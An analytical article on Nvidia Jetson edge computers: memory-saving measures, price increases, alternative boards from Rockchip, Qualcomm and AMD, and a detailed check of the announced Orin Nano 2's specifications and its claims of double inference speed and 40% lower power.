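The company's worked example is an assistant for Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot that can see, listen and talk. The original version ran on a 16 GB Orin NX. Turning off the graphical desktop reduced the system's memory use from 1.8 to 1.1 GB, and quantization reduced the vision language model from 6.6 to 2.2 GB. The assistant now needs 4.5 GB and runs on an 8 GB Orin Nano, where about 7.6 GB is available to programs. At July's prices, the smaller module costs $600 less.

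Quantization accounts for 4.4 of the 5.1 GB saved in those two steps, and developers were using it on Jetsons well before 2026. A team that already runs a 4-bit model in llama.cpp can expect to save far less. Nvidia's maximum savings for the operating system and the video program add up to about 1.4 GB.

In *Saving RAM Memory on NVIDIA Jetson with Agent Skills*, González tested the skills on an 8 GB Orin Nano kit for RidgeRun, a company that sells Jetson engineering services. Turning off the desktop freed 757 MiB while the computer was idle. During a language model test, it reduced memory use by only 240 MB, from 6,235 to 5,995 MB, but the data moved to much slower storage for lack of room also fell from 610 MB to 1 MB. Removing the memory reserved for a display freed only 68 MB more. These savings are modest, but on an 8 GB module they can determine whether a model runs smoothly.

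Nvidia also named customers who had moved to modules with less memory. SandStar, which makes systems for shops, cut its memory use by up to 4 GB and switched from the 16 GB Orin NX to the 8 GB version. The humanoid robot makers UBTech and Agile Robots, along with Connect Tech, cut theirs by up to 15 GB and moved from the 64 GB AGX Orin to the 32 GB one, which is now $1,200 cheaper. Each company saved less memory than it gave up, so all of them must have had some to spare; SandStar, for example, can't have been using much more than 12 GB of its 16.

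Nvidia says customers can move down a size without losing performance. It gave no before-and-after speeds for these companies, so it's hard to judge how much that depends on the product.

### What else robot builders could buy

The price rises prompted a discussion on the forum of Open Robotics, the organization behind ROS, a widely used set of open-source tools for programming robots. In *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, a regular Jetson user asked what others ran their robots on, and worried that students and hobbyists could no longer afford a Jetson. Other users named several alternatives and shared prices and experiences, but no side-by-side speed tests.

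The cheapest was the RK3588, a chip from the Chinese company Rockchip with eight processor cores and a separate AI accelerator. According to one participant, boards with 8 GB start at $200, half the price of the Orin Nano Super kit. The chip can also compress video in hardware, which the Orin Nano can't. A developer who uses this feature to control robots remotely highly recommended it, but another warned that some Linux video drivers were still missing.

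The RK3588's weak point for language models is memory bandwidth. The NanoPC-T6, an RK3588 board that one participant uses, has a 64-bit connection to LPDDR4X memory running at 2,133 MHz, which gives it about 34 GB/s. That is a third of the Orin Nano Super's bandwidth, so a language model could generate text at most a third as fast if bandwidth is the limit. Samsung has also stopped making LPDDR4X, so although the board may be cheap now, its maker faces a memory supply problem similar to the one that ended the Xavier modules.

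The Ventuno Q, from Qualcomm's Arduino brand, appears to offer more memory for less money. One participant in the discussion gave its price as $260 with 16 GB, which is twice the Orin Nano's memory for $139 less than Nvidia's kit. The board had only just come out, and nobody in the discussion reported using one in a robot.

AMD's Strix Halo chips support up to 128 GB of memory at 256 GB/s, which is close to the larger Thor modules. But AMD rates them for 45 to 120 watts, compared with 25 watts for the Orin Nano Super, so they suit a large wheeled robot better than a drone. One developer found Strix Halo promising but hadn't yet put it in a robot.

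An ordinary small computer may be enough to run a language model in a fixed location. In *Building & Benchmarking*, the blogger dnhkng built a machine around the 16 GB Orin NX, then compared it on paper with Apple's Mac mini M4, which has 16 GB of memory with 120 GB/s of bandwidth. The blogger thought the Mac was probably the better choice for quiet everyday use, but had not tested the same workload on it.

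The main argument for staying with Jetson is CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. A lot of robotics software depends on CUDA, and code written for it doesn't run on Rockchip, Qualcomm or AMD chips without changes. Nvidia says Jetson has more than 2.5 million developers, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Jetson Thor computers for mainstream robotics and edge AI*, so a newcomer is likely to find that someone has already solved a given problem. One forum participant who had researched the alternatives still considered Jetson the lowest-risk option for vision software that needs 16-bit precision. Another, who had used Rockchip boards, found that their immature tools caused trouble later.

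The savings also have to cover the cost of switching. Replacing 200 Orin Nano Super kits with $200 boards would save about $40,000, which wouldn't pay for much engineering time if the team has to rewrite and retest its vision software.

One way to keep CUDA and avoid the Jetson price is to connect a desktop graphics card to a Raspberry Pi. A participant suggested the RTX 5050, which costs about $350 and has as many GPU cores as the AGX Thor kit. But it has only 8 GB of memory, compared with Thor's 128 GB, and the card alone draws more power than many small robots can supply.

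Teams have the strongest reason to leave Nvidia when their robot doesn't need CUDA. If it only has to detect a few kinds of objects, a cheaper chip may be enough, and the team would depend less on a supplier that doubled some prices without explanation. But changing supplier doesn't avoid the shortage. The Raspberry Pi has become more expensive too, and CNX Software reports that some single-board computers have quadrupled in price since 2024.

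At list prices, a robot company buying 200 Orin Nano modules now pays $20,000 more than before, and one buying 200 of the 8 GB Orin NX pays $50,000 more. As Orin prices crept up, one developer in the discussion began working with a mix of Jetsons and mini-PCs with Intel graphics. The developer's team has moved some lighter perception tasks to the mini-PCs but still uses Jetsons for work that relies heavily on CUDA.

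## The announcement of August 25, 2026 and the new chip

Nvidia announced the Orin Nano 2 about five weeks after the price of every Jetson went up. The company promised twice the inference speed of the Orin Nano Super, or the same speed with 40% less power, in a module of the same size. Its press release includes no price and few technical details beyond 78 TOPS, 8 GB of memory and an eight-core Arm processor.

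Most of the other specifications come from a press briefing and from companies and websites that follow Jetson. In early November, Nvidia's specification page for the Orin family still covered only the older modules. The figures in the right-hand column below come mainly from JetsonHacks, and some could change before release.

| | Orin Nano Super | Orin Nano 2 (announced) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse 8-bit peak | 67 TOPS | 78 TOPS |
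| Processor cores | 6 Arm A78AE | 8 Arm A78 |
| Memory | 8 GB LPDDR5 | 8 GB LPDDR5X |
| Memory bandwidth | 102 GB/s | 120 GB/s |
| Power modes | 7–25 W | 15–40 W |
| PCIe (drives and add-on cards) | Gen3: one 4-lane link, three 1-lane links | Gen4: one 4-lane link, two 1-lane links |
| Video encoding | on the processor cores | in hardware |
| Size and connector | 69.6 × 45 mm, 260 pins | 69.6 × 45 mm, 260 pins |
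| Module price | $399 | not announced |

Nvidia's press release doesn't label the 78 TOPS figure as sparse or dense, but ServeTheHome lists it as sparse. The dense peak should therefore be about 39 TOPS, compared with 33 for the old module.

### What the changes do for a robot or camera

Memory bandwidth rises by about 18%, which raises the limit on text generation speed by the same proportion. For a model with 5 GB of weights, the limit goes from about 20 tokens per second to 24. The gain comes entirely from faster memory chips. ServeTheHome lists them at 7,500 million transfers per second, which gives 120 GB/s over a 128-bit connection like the old module's. Memory capacity hasn't changed, so a model that is too large for the old module will generally be too large for the new one.

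The CPU cores run most tasks that the GPU doesn't, such as reading sensors, planning a path and controlling motors. Two more cores give these tasks a third more capacity if the clock speed stays the same. Nvidia hasn't disclosed the clock speeds, according to *NVIDIA unveils Jetson Orin Nano 2, bringing performance and efficiency upgrades* (Dakić, 2026).

The video encoder, a feature Nvidia had dropped when it replaced the Jetson Nano, also frees up processor cores. Encoding a 1080p stream at 30 frames per second occupies one or two of the Orin Nano Super's six cores, while the Orin Nano 2 would have all eight of its cores available for other work. JetsonHacks lists the new encoder's capacity as eight such streams at once, or one 4K stream at 60 frames per second. A recorder in a small shop could therefore compress footage from eight cameras, and a drone could send live video to an operator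 without taking processor time away from navigation.

JetsonHacks mentions only the H.264 video format for the new encoder. The Orin NX can also encode in H.265, a newer format that takes less space for the same picture quality. JetsonHacks may have left out H.265, so a camera maker that needs it should check the data sheet when Nvidia publishes one.

PCIe Gen4 carries about 2 GB/s per lane, twice as much as Gen3. A drive on the four-lane link could load a 5 GB model in about 0.6 seconds at best, instead of 1.3, if the drive and the carrier board also support the higher speed. This would help a robot that switches between models or has to restart quickly.

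The new module also has one fewer PCIe link, with six lanes instead of seven, which could be a problem for some existing boards. The current developer kit has a four-lane drive slot, a two-lane drive slot and a third slot that usually holds a Wi-Fi card, and together these probably use all seven of the old module's lanes.

### No mode below 15 watts

The lowest power mode Nvidia has announced for the Orin Nano 2 is 15 watts. The old module has a 7-watt mode, which suits a solar-powered camera or a small robot that has to run all day on a battery. A power mode sets a maximum, so the new module may well draw less than 15 watts under light load, but the designer still has to provide enough power and cooling for the full 15.

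Nvidia could add a lower mode before release, and it already lets customers create their own modes for the existing Orin modules. For now, a company that needs a guaranteed 7-watt limit has to plan around the old module. Dakić reports that Nvidia will keep making it until the first quarter of 2032. (In January 2025 Nvidia had promised to supply Orin "through 2032", which sounds like several months more.)

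Dakić reports that the 40-watt mode is meant for Orin NX users who want a cheaper module, and that Nvidia doesn't expect most Orin Nano Super users to need it. The 8 GB Orin NX costs $649, but Nvidia hasn't announced a price for the Orin Nano 2, so the size of any saving is unknown. Customers who switch might also lose some computing power. The Orin NX has a separate AI accelerator, which contributes 40 of its 117 sparse TOPS, and Nvidia hasn't mentioned one in the Orin Nano 2.

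### What a drop-in replacement requires

Nvidia designed the module as a drop-in replacement for existing Orin customers, according to *Jetson Orin Nano 2 doubles inference performance for robotics on the edge* (Demaitre, 2026). Nvidia also said its existing software would run on the new module. If so, a manufacturer could in principle swap the old module for the new one.

The size and connector are the same, but some pins may have different functions. The Jetson Nano and the Orin Nano are also the same size, and they aren't pin-compatible. If JetsonHacks is right about the missing PCIe link, at least a few pins must differ on the new module. Boards that already support both the Orin Nano and the Orin NX are probably the safest candidates for a swap, since the Orin NX can draw 40 watts.

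A carrier board designed for the old module's 25 watts may not be able to deliver the new module's 40. The old module accepts 5 to 20 volts, according to Nvidia's data sheet. At 5 volts, 25 watts requires 5 amps and 40 watts requires 8. At 20 volts, 40 watts requires only 2 amps. Nvidia hasn't published the new module's voltage range.

Some boards can't supply even that much. Auvidea's *JN30D Overview* describes a carrier board for the original Jetson Nano that gets 15 watts (3 amps at 5 volts) through its USB-C port, and warns that stronger modules may exceed this. On a board with that supply, the Orin Nano 2 could use all 15 watts in its lowest power mode, leaving nothing for cameras or a drive.

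Cooling is hardest in a sealed case without a fan. Premio, a maker of industrial computers, sells a fanless model, the JCO-1000-ORN, that takes either an Orin Nano or Orin NX. Premio's *What Is Super Mode on NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano and NX* rates it for surrounding temperatures of up to 60°C at 15 watts, 55°C at 25 watts and 40°C at 40 watts. A metal box in direct sun can easily get hotter than 40°C.

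Premio plans to offer the Orin Nano 2 in the same computer, according to Premio's *What Is NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano 2?*. If Nvidia's efficiency claim holds, a customer who now runs the old module at 25 watts could do the same work with the new one at 15 watts, and the computer's temperature limit would rise by 5°C. Doubling the speed would lower the limit by 15°C unless Premio improves the cooling.

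A company that mainly wants lower power consumption can therefore probably just swap in the new module, but one that wants the advertised speed may need a new power supply, a larger heat sink or a fan. Antmicro, which designs carrier boards, already offers to help customers move existing products to the new module.

### Why it has to be a new chip

The Orin Nano Super uses Nvidia's large Orin chip with about half of its units switched off. Judging by the specifications, Nvidia could have made the Orin Nano 2 by switching some of them back on. The full chip has more than enough processor and GPU cores for the new computer, as well as a video encoder and PCIe Gen4.

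ServeTheHome explains that the Orin Nano 2 can't use the original Orin chip because that chip's memory controller doesn't support LPDDR5X. Nvidia also told reporters that it had changed the "architecture and microarchitecture" of the GPU to get more work out of its tensor cores, which it couldn't do in an existing chip. Dakić also reports that Nvidia described the silicon as brand new.

Nvidia hasn't explained what it changed in the GPU. ServeTheHome points out that more or wider tensor cores would have raised the peak figure, which rose by only 16%. The remaining possibility is improvements that keep the cores busy more of the time. A peak figure assumes that a tensor core starts a new multiplication at every clock tick, but in practice the cores often wait for data. Moving data to them sooner, or storing more of it close by, would speed up real programs without raising the peak figure.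 This is presumably why Nvidia told Dakić that the old and new TOPS figures aren't directly comparable.

Nvidia hasn't said how large the new chip is either. ServeTheHome wondered whether it is an "Orin Lite", with only the parts an entry-level module needs, but couldn't tell from the outside. That design would make sense, since Nvidia would stop paying for units that it then switches off.

### How many cores it has

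JetsonHacks and Premio both report that the GPU has 1,536 CUDA cores, the general-purpose units of an Nvidia GPU. ServeTheHome lists the same number with a question mark and reports that the chip has 32 tensor cores. Nvidia's press release includes neither number.

An ordinary Orin GPU would not have both 1,536 CUDA cores and 32 tensor cores. Nvidia builds the GPU from identical blocks, each with 128 CUDA cores and 4 tensor cores. Every Orin module on Nvidia's specification page follows this ratio, from the smallest (512 CUDA cores and 16 tensor cores) to the largest (2,048 and 64). At this ratio, a chip with 1,536 CUDA cores would have 12 blocks and 48 tensor cores, while a chip with 32 tensor cores would have 8 blocks and 1,024 CUDA cores.

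The TOPS figure can be used to test both versions, though the calculation below is an inference that Nvidia has not published. The old module's peak of 67 sparse TOPS at 1,020 MHz works out to about 2,048 sparse operations per clock cycle for each of its 32 tensor cores.

The Orin NX confirms this number. Nvidia lists its GPU at 77 sparse TOPS with 32 tensor cores at 1,173 MHz, and 32 × 1.173 billion × 2,048 is 76.9 trillion. If the new tensor cores also perform 2,048 operations per tick, one can work out the clock speed that 78 TOPS requires:

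| | 32 tensor cores | 48 tensor cores |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA cores in Orin's usual layout | 1,024 | 1,536 |
| Clock speed needed for 78 TOPS | 1.19 GHz | 0.79 GHz |
| Compared with the old module | 17% faster | 22% slower |

A GPU clock of 1.19 GHz seems more plausible. It nearly matches the clock of the Orin NX, which has the same 40-watt maximum, and Dakić also expected slightly higher clocks than before. It would be odd for Nvidia to raise the power limit by 60% and then run the GPU more slowly.

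But 0.79 GHz isn't absurd. A chip that runs more slowly can use a lower voltage, and power consumption falls steeply with voltage, so a larger, slower GPU is a standard way to save energy. That design would also fit the claim that the new module matches the old one at 15 watts. Three sources give the figure of 1,536, although all three may have taken it from the same Nvidia slide. JetsonHacks' table also has an error elsewhere, listing the 8 GB Orin NX with 512 CUDA cores instead of the 1,024 that Nvidia lists.

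Both numbers could be right if Nvidia changed the layout, for example by putting 192 CUDA cores in each block or by switching off a third of the tensor cores. In the usual layout, 32-bit arithmetic throughput outside the tensor cores would rise by about 17% whether the chip has 8 blocks or 12, because a lower clock speed would offset the extra cores. With 1,536 CUDA cores at 1.19 GHz, it would rise by 75%, which could speed up work such as correcting lens distortion or unpacking 4-bit weights.

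### Whether it is the Nintendo Switch 2 chip

Nintendo's 2025 games console, the Switch 2, also contains an Nvidia chip from the Orin family. heise online's *Switch 2* reports that the YouTube channel Geekerwan took one apart before the launch and identified eight Arm processor cores, an Ampere GPU with 1,536 CUDA cores and a 128-bit connection to LPDDR5X memory. heise online expected a memory bandwidth of either 102.4 or 120 GB/s. These specifications are so close to the Orin Nano 2's that two readers commenting on ServeTheHome's article suggested the chips might be the same.

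Using the console chip would make financial sense, because Nvidia has already paid to develop it and produces it in large numbers. One reader put its area at about 200 square millimeters, compared with 448 for the original Orin. If those figures are right, Nvidia could get more than twice as many chips from each silicon wafer. The reader also noted that photographs of the chip appear to show eight PCIe lanes, which is more than the console seems to use and enough for the six that the Orin Nano 2 needs.

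JetsonHacks argues against it because of the processor cores. Jetson modules use the A78AE, a core Arm developed for cars and similar machines, while the Switch 2 uses the A78C. JetsonHacks says Nvidia chooses Jetson cores for predictable timing, because a robot's control program has to finish each step within a fixed time, whereas a console can tolerate an occasional delay. This is a good reason to expect A78AE cores in the new module, but the evidence comes from other Jetson modules. So far the announcement and the reports on it mention only an Arm CPU or a Cortex-A78. heise online also thinks the two cores differ mostly in their certification for use in cars.

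Another comment on ServeTheHome's article is about the connections. A Jetson needs Ethernet, many camera inputs and pins for sensors and motors, which are of little use to a console. Nvidia could add Ethernet with a separate chip on the module, but the camera inputs would be harder to add afterward. The console chip also has a unit for decompressing game files, according to Android Authority, and a robot doesn't need one.

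The console chip's age is stronger evidence. The die is marked 2021, according to TweakTown's *Nintendo Switch 2 motherboard and SoC dieshot*. That date is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description of brand-new silicon, unless Nvidia has since revised the console chip or meant only that the silicon is new to Jetson.

Clock speeds don't settle the question. TechSpot's *Nintendo's full Switch 2 tech specs confirmed* lists the console's GPU at 561 MHz in handheld mode and 1,007 MHz when docked. An Orin Nano 2 with 48 tensor cores would need to run at about 790 MHz, which is between the two.

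The two chips most likely share large parts of their design but are not identical, which can be checked under a microscope once the module is on sale. ServeTheHome takes the new chip as a sign that robotics has become a large enough business to pay for its own chip, since earlier Jetsons used chips that Nvidia also sold for cars and other devices. That conclusion is weaker if a console project paid for much of the design.

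### Why Nvidia stayed with Ampere

Ampere dates from 2020, so it will be about seven years old when the Orin Nano 2 ships. One likely reason for using it again is that Nvidia canceled Atlan, the processor for self-driving cars that should have followed Orin. Nvidia announced Atlan in 2021. It planned to deliver samples in 2023 and have the chip in cars in 2025, according to Nvidia's *A Data Center on Wheels*.

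Nvidia canceled Atlan and replaced it with the more powerful Thor on September 20, 2022, the day it announced the first Orin Nano, as Smith (2022) reported in *NVIDIA Drops DRIVE Atlan SoC, Introduces 2 PFLOPS DRIVE Thor*. ServeTheHome considers Thor too large and expensive for an entry-level module, and notes that four years was ample time to develop another Orin chip to fill the gap. Nvidia hasn't said whether the new chip came about this way.

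Manufacturing probably also played a part. Engineers design a chip for a particular factory process, and moving it to another takes a lot of work. Nvidia already has Orin's building blocks for Samsung's 8-nanometer process, while Thor's are for the 4- and 3-nanometer processes of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. ServeTheHome notes that other AI products already create heavy demand for TSMC's processes. A cheap robotics module made there would have to compete for capacity with data-center chips that sell for far more.

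Nvidia hasn't confirmed that Samsung makes the new chip. If Samsung does, the process is old. heise online dates it to 2017 or 2018 and describes it as less efficient than newer ones. The promised energy savings would then have to come from the new design and the new memory rather than from smaller transistors.

Ampere's main technical disadvantage is that it can't calculate in FP8 or FP4, which are 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. On chips that support FP4, the tensor cores can work up to twice as fast in FP4 as at 8 bits.

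Developers can still store a model's weights in 4 bits on the Orin Nano 2. In its January 2025 tests, Nvidia ran several vision language models in FP4 on the older Orin modules, even though their tensor cores have no FP4 arithmetic. Storing weights in 4 bits speeds up text generation, but not the arithmetic that takes most of the time when a model processes long prompts and camera images.

The T2000, the smallest of the new Thor modules, has a peak computing speed at 4 bits about five times the Orin Nano 2's peak at 8 bits, but its memory bandwidth is only 14% higher. The Orin Nano 2's older design shouldn't matter much for a robot that mostly talks, if the model fits in 8 GB. A robot that has to interpret a constant stream of images could benefit a lot more from Thor.

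## How far the claims of double speed and 40% less power can be checked

Nvidia's two performance claims for the Orin Nano 2 apply to different power modes. Nvidia says the module has "2x the inference performance" of the Orin Nano Super. It also says in its press release that the module's 15-watt mode "consumes 40% less power to deliver the same performance as its predecessor", which compares 15 watts with 25. The release doesn't give the power needed for double speed, but according to ServeTheHome, the new module needs its 40-watt mode to be twice as fast as the old one at 25 watts.

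A robot can therefore have double the speed or the lower power draw, but not both at once. The claimed gain in efficiency also differs a lot between the two modes:

| | Old module, 25 W | New module, 15 W | New module, 40 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed speed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Speed per watt | 1 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Energy for the same work | 100% | 60% | 80% |

Nvidia hasn't said how fast the new module is at 25 watts, which many owners would like to know. A smooth curve through the two claimed points would put it at about 1.4 times the old module's speed, but that is only an estimate.

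The 1.67 figure also slightly overstates the improvement, because the old module becomes more efficient at lower power too. At its original 15-watt settings, the old module generated 14 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B, 73% of its speed in the faster mode. If the new module generates 19 tokens per second at 15 watts, it is 1.37 times as fast as the old one at the same power. Across the seven language models in Nvidia's tests, the same calculation gives ratios of 1.28 to 1.63.

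All of these figures use power limits, not actual power draw, and leave out the rest of the machine. If a robot's motors, sensors and radios use 75 watts, cutting the computer from 25 watts to 15 reduces the total by 10%.

### What Nvidia has disclosed about its tests

The press release lists models that the new module can run, including Nvidia's Cosmos and Nemotron, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, but doesn't identify which of them ran twice as fast. Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones* reports that the doubling is in tokens per second, so it applies to models that generate text. Nvidia hasn't disclosed the software, weight precision or prompt length it used, or whether the doubling is an average or the best result. Premio, which plans to sell computers with the module, describes the gain as "up to" double, depending on the workload.

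"Tokens per second" can mean the speed of one answer or the combined speed of several. In Jetson AI Lab's *Nemotron3 Nano 4B*, an AGX Orin running the vLLM software generates 19.9 tokens per second for a single request, but 72.9 in total when it serves several requests together. A robot talking to one person benefits only from the single-request speed.

The speed claim also depends on the old module's power mode. A user called richer.chan asked on Nvidia's forum why a test ran slower than Nvidia's published result, and Nvidia's support replied that the published tests used what Nvidia elsewhere calls MAXN SUPER, the uncapped mode. The GPU's top clock speed is different in the 25-watt mode. If Nvidia ran the old module in 25-watt mode when comparing it with the new one, the old module was probably slower than in Nvidia's own tables, and its speed would be easier to double.

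### Why Llama 3.1 8B can't double

Peak arithmetic rises by only 16% and memory bandwidth by 18%, from 102 to 120 GB/s. Neither increase suggests a doubling of speed. A task that already used all of the old module's peak arithmetic or memory bandwidth could run at most about 1.2 times as fast on the new one, however the GPU was redesigned.

In ordinary text generation with Llama 3.1 8B, the old module uses about 84% of its available bandwidth. The model's 4-bit weights take up about 4.5 GB, so at the 19.14 tokens per second that Jetson AI Lab lists, the module reads about 86 GB/s. At 120 GB/s, the same model could generate at most 27 tokens per second, 1.4 times the listed speed.

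The 4.5 GB is slightly too high. The 8 GB Orin NX, which also has 102 GB/s, ran the model at 23.1 tokens per second, so it can't have read more than about 4.4 GB per token. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact size, though. To double to 38 tokens per second, the new module could read no more than 3.1 GB per token, but eight billion weights at half a byte each take up 4 GB.

The Orin NX also offers a rough forecast based on real hardware. Its GPU has almost the same peak as the new module's (77 sparse TOPS against 78) and it has the same 40-watt limit. What it lacks is the faster memory. Raising its measured speeds by 18% gives an idea of what the Orin Nano 2 would do if Nvidia had changed nothing else in the design:

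| Model (4-bit) | Old module (tokens/s) | Orin NX 8GB (tokens/s) | Orin NX plus 18% | Gain over old module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 | 13.4 | 15.7 | 1.71× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.1 | 23.1 | 27.2 | 1.42× |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.0 | 39.3 | 46.2 | 1.32× |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.8 | 23.8 | 28.0 | 1.28× |
| Phi 3.5 | 38.1 | 41.3 | 48.6 | 1.28× |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.1 | 46.5 | 54.7 | 1.27× |
| SmolLM2 | 64.5 | 69.8 | 82.1 | 1.27× |

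None of the seven is forecast to double in speed, and five gain about 30%. The forecast is optimistic in assuming that speed rises by the full increase in bandwidth, which rarely happens. But it leaves out the redesigned GPU, which could speed up any part of the work not spent waiting for memory.

Using the 40-watt mode for such a model could waste energy. If the new module drew the full 40 watts while generating 27 tokens per second, it would use about 1.5 joules per token, compared with 1.3 for the old one at 25 watts. It may well draw less, since cores waiting for memory need less power than busy ones. Someone who mainly wants to generate text with a model like this should probably try the lower modes first.

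### Where doubling is possible

The Llama calculation works for any task:

**largest possible gain = rise in the limit ÷ share of the old limit already in use**

For Llama 3.1 8B, the maximum speedup is 1.18 ÷ 0.84, or 1.4. A program can run twice as fast only if it used no more than about 59% of the old module's bandwidth and about 58% of its peak arithmetic. Many real programs use less than both.

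One is the 9-billion-weight version of Nemotron Nano, Nvidia's family of small language models. Su, writing for Nvidia in *As Open Models Spark AI Boom, NVIDIA Jetson Brings It to Life*, gives its speed on the Orin Nano Super as 9 tokens per second with llama.cpp, but doesn't mention the file size. If the model used the same 4-bit format as the smaller Nemotron Nano, which averages 5.7 bits per weight because some parts are kept at higher precision, it was about 6.4 GB. In that case, the old module used 57% of its bandwidth, and doubling the speed is just about possible but would take a remarkable 96% of the new module's bandwidth. A smaller file would require less bandwidth.

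The 4-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Nano has more room for a speedup, and there are three published timings of it on the old module. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* (2026) reports 18 tokens per second. Antwon (2026), in *Benchmarking Nemotron 3 Nano 4B on the Jetson Orin Nano Super*, measured 15.9 with the same 4-bit format and llama.cpp software. Jetson AI Lab lists 12.7 for a prompt of about 2,000 tokens and an answer of 128. The model file is 2.8 GB, so memory bandwidth limits the old module to 36 tokens per second and the new one to 42. Depending on the measurement, the old module used between 35 and 50% of its bandwidth, and the new one could in principle be 2.4 to 3.3 times as fast.

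Cosmos Reason2-2B, a small vision language model for robots, also runs far below its limit. AI Productivity's *NVIDIA Cosmos Reason2-2B Runs on Sub-$500 Jetson Orin Nano at 17 Tokens/sec* reports 16 to 17 tokens per second and credits Nvidia and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The tutorial it seems to mean, Hugging Face's *Deploying Open Source Vision Language Models (VLM) on Jetson* (2026), uses 8-bit weights and gives no speed. The 4-bit version comes from Embedl, a company that adapts models to particular hardware and announced it in a forum thread, *Cosmos-Reason2-2B running on Jetson Orin Nano*, so the speed figure is probably Embedl's as well.

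Embedl's *Cosmos Reason2 2B W4A16* reports about 71 tokens per second on an AGX Orin, which has 205 GB/s of bandwidth. At that speed, the AGX Orin can read at most 2.9 GB per token, so the Orin Nano Super has enough bandwidth for at least 35 tokens per second. If the figure of 16 to 17 tokens per second is right, the Orin Nano Super was running at less than half its bandwidth limit, and the Orin Nano 2 could double that speed without running out of bandwidth.

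### Why the old module leaves bandwidth unused

Antwon's test of 15 versions of the 4-billion-weight Nemotron, each compressed in a different way, suggests that bandwidth isn't the only limit on speed. If it were, smaller files would always be faster, but a 2.51 GiB version ran at 18.8 tokens per second and a 2.19 GiB version at only 16.6. The larger file uses a simple 4-bit format, and the smaller one uses a more elaborate 3-bit format that presumably takes more work to unpack. None of the 15 versions used more than about half of the bandwidth.

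The new GPU could speed up this unpacking if it has the 1,536 CUDA cores that JetsonHacks lists and its clock speed doesn't fall.

Low memory is another possible cause. The Hugging Face tutorial turns off CUDA graphs on the Orin Nano to make the model fit. A CUDA graph lets the processor start a sequence of GPU operations with one command. Without one, the processor has to start each operation separately, and the GPU may wait in between. The tutorial warns readers to expect slow answers with these settings. The new module has the same 8 GB of memory, so the problem remains, although its two extra processor cores could help a little if other programs are competing for the processor.

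Better software could also speed up the old module. MLC, the software behind Nvidia's Llama result, used 84% of the bandwidth, compared with about half for llama.cpp running Nemotron. MLC might not do as well with Nemotron, which is a very different model from Llama. But Nvidia's *Unlock Faster, Smarter Edge Models with 7x Gen AI Performance* reports that software updates made the AGX Thor up to 3.5 times as fast in about a month, on the same models with the same quantization. If the new module were tested with 2027 software and the old one with 2025 software, it would be hard to tell how much of any speedup came from the chip.

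### "More than 20 tokens per second"

The only speed that Nvidia has given for the new module comes from Deepu Talla, its vice president of robotics and edge AI. Talla told reporters that the Orin Nano 2 can generate more than 20 tokens per second with Nemotron Nano. Electronic Design, which reports this, mentions neither the model's size nor the software, and the size changes the meaning completely:

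| If Talla meant | Old module (tokens/s) | Gain at 20 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 9 | 2.2× |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, Nvidia's result | 18 | 1.1× |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, Antwon's result | 15.9 | 1.3× |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, Jetson AI Lab's result | 12.7 | 1.6× |

The 9B model fits the claim of double speed much better than the 4B model. Talla also said that compact frontier models usually have 5 to 30 billion weights, which would exclude the 4B model. But a 6.4 GB file can't reach 20 tokens per second by ordinary decoding, because that would need 128 GB/s of bandwidth, more than the computer has. Reaching Talla's figure would require a file smaller than 6 GB or speculative decoding.

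If Talla meant the 4B model, "more than 20" tokens per second isn't impressive by itself. Antwon's most compressed version of that model already ran at 20.2 tokens per second on the old module in March 2026, although Antwon didn't check the quality of its answers. But Talla's figure could be cautious, and the actual speed could be higher, say 30.

### Better tensor cores, long prompts and images

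Nvidia attributes the doubling to improved tensor cores as well as faster memory. Tensor cores matter most in prefill and in image models. Nvidia redesigned them to increase throughput in practice, with little change in peak throughput, so the gain depends on how close the old module came to its peak.

*Performance discrepancy* (2026), a thread on Nvidia's forum, has useful measurements. A user timed the multiplication of two square matrices of 16-bit numbers on the Orin Nano Super, using TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained models:

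| Matrix size | Trillion operations per second | Share of the 17 trillion peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 6.7 | 39% |
| 2,048 | 8.1 | 48% |
| 4,096 | 9.6 | 56% |
| 8,192 | 10.5 | 62% |

After about five hours of tuning with CUTLASS, an Nvidia library for writing such multiplications, the user reached 13.1 trillion, or 77% of the peak. Nvidia's support replied that it generally expects 60 to 70%.

If the new module's 16-bit peak also rises by 16%, it will be just under 20 trillion operations per second. The largest multiplication then couldn't double in speed, since that would take 21 trillion. The smallest could, and would use 68% of the new peak. Better tensor cores could help most with small and medium-sized multiplications, which are common when a robot handles one picture or one short command at a time.

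Image models also seem to have room to run faster. The old module ran ViT-Base, a common image classifier, on 158 pictures per second. Each picture takes about 35 billion operations, so the module performed 5.5 trillion operations per second, a third of its peak. The Orin NX, with its similar peak and 40 watts, was only 1.15 to 1.27 times as fast as the old module on the seven image models in Nvidia's tests. A doubling on these models would therefore have to come mostly from the new GPU design. That would be a real achievement, and it would help a camera or drone more than faster text generation would.

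The computer also seems to be far from any limit when reading a prompt. Antwon measured 302 tokens per second for the 4B Nemotron, or about 2.4 trillion operations per second, which is 14% of the peak. But the prompt was just over 50 words long, too short to use the cores fully, so a longer one would be a better test.

None of this helps much if Talla's "tokens per second" counts only the generated text. If Nvidia divided the answer's length by the total time, including time spent processing a picture and the prompt, faster tensor cores would raise the result even if decoding barely improved. They would not raise it if Nvidia timed only the decoding.

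### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding can take text generation beyond the bandwidth limit for ordinary decoding. Suppose the draft model proposes *k* tokens and the main model accepts each with probability *a*. A proposal only counts if the main model also accepted all those before it, and the main model always adds one token of its own. On average, one pass then gives:

**tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ**

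If the draft model proposes five tokens at a time, each pass yields about 2 tokens at a 50% acceptance rate, 3.7 at 80% and 1.4 at 30%. Running the draft model takes time, which reduces the gain and can make generation slower overall when the acceptance rate is low. The final text is the same as the main model would have produced alone.

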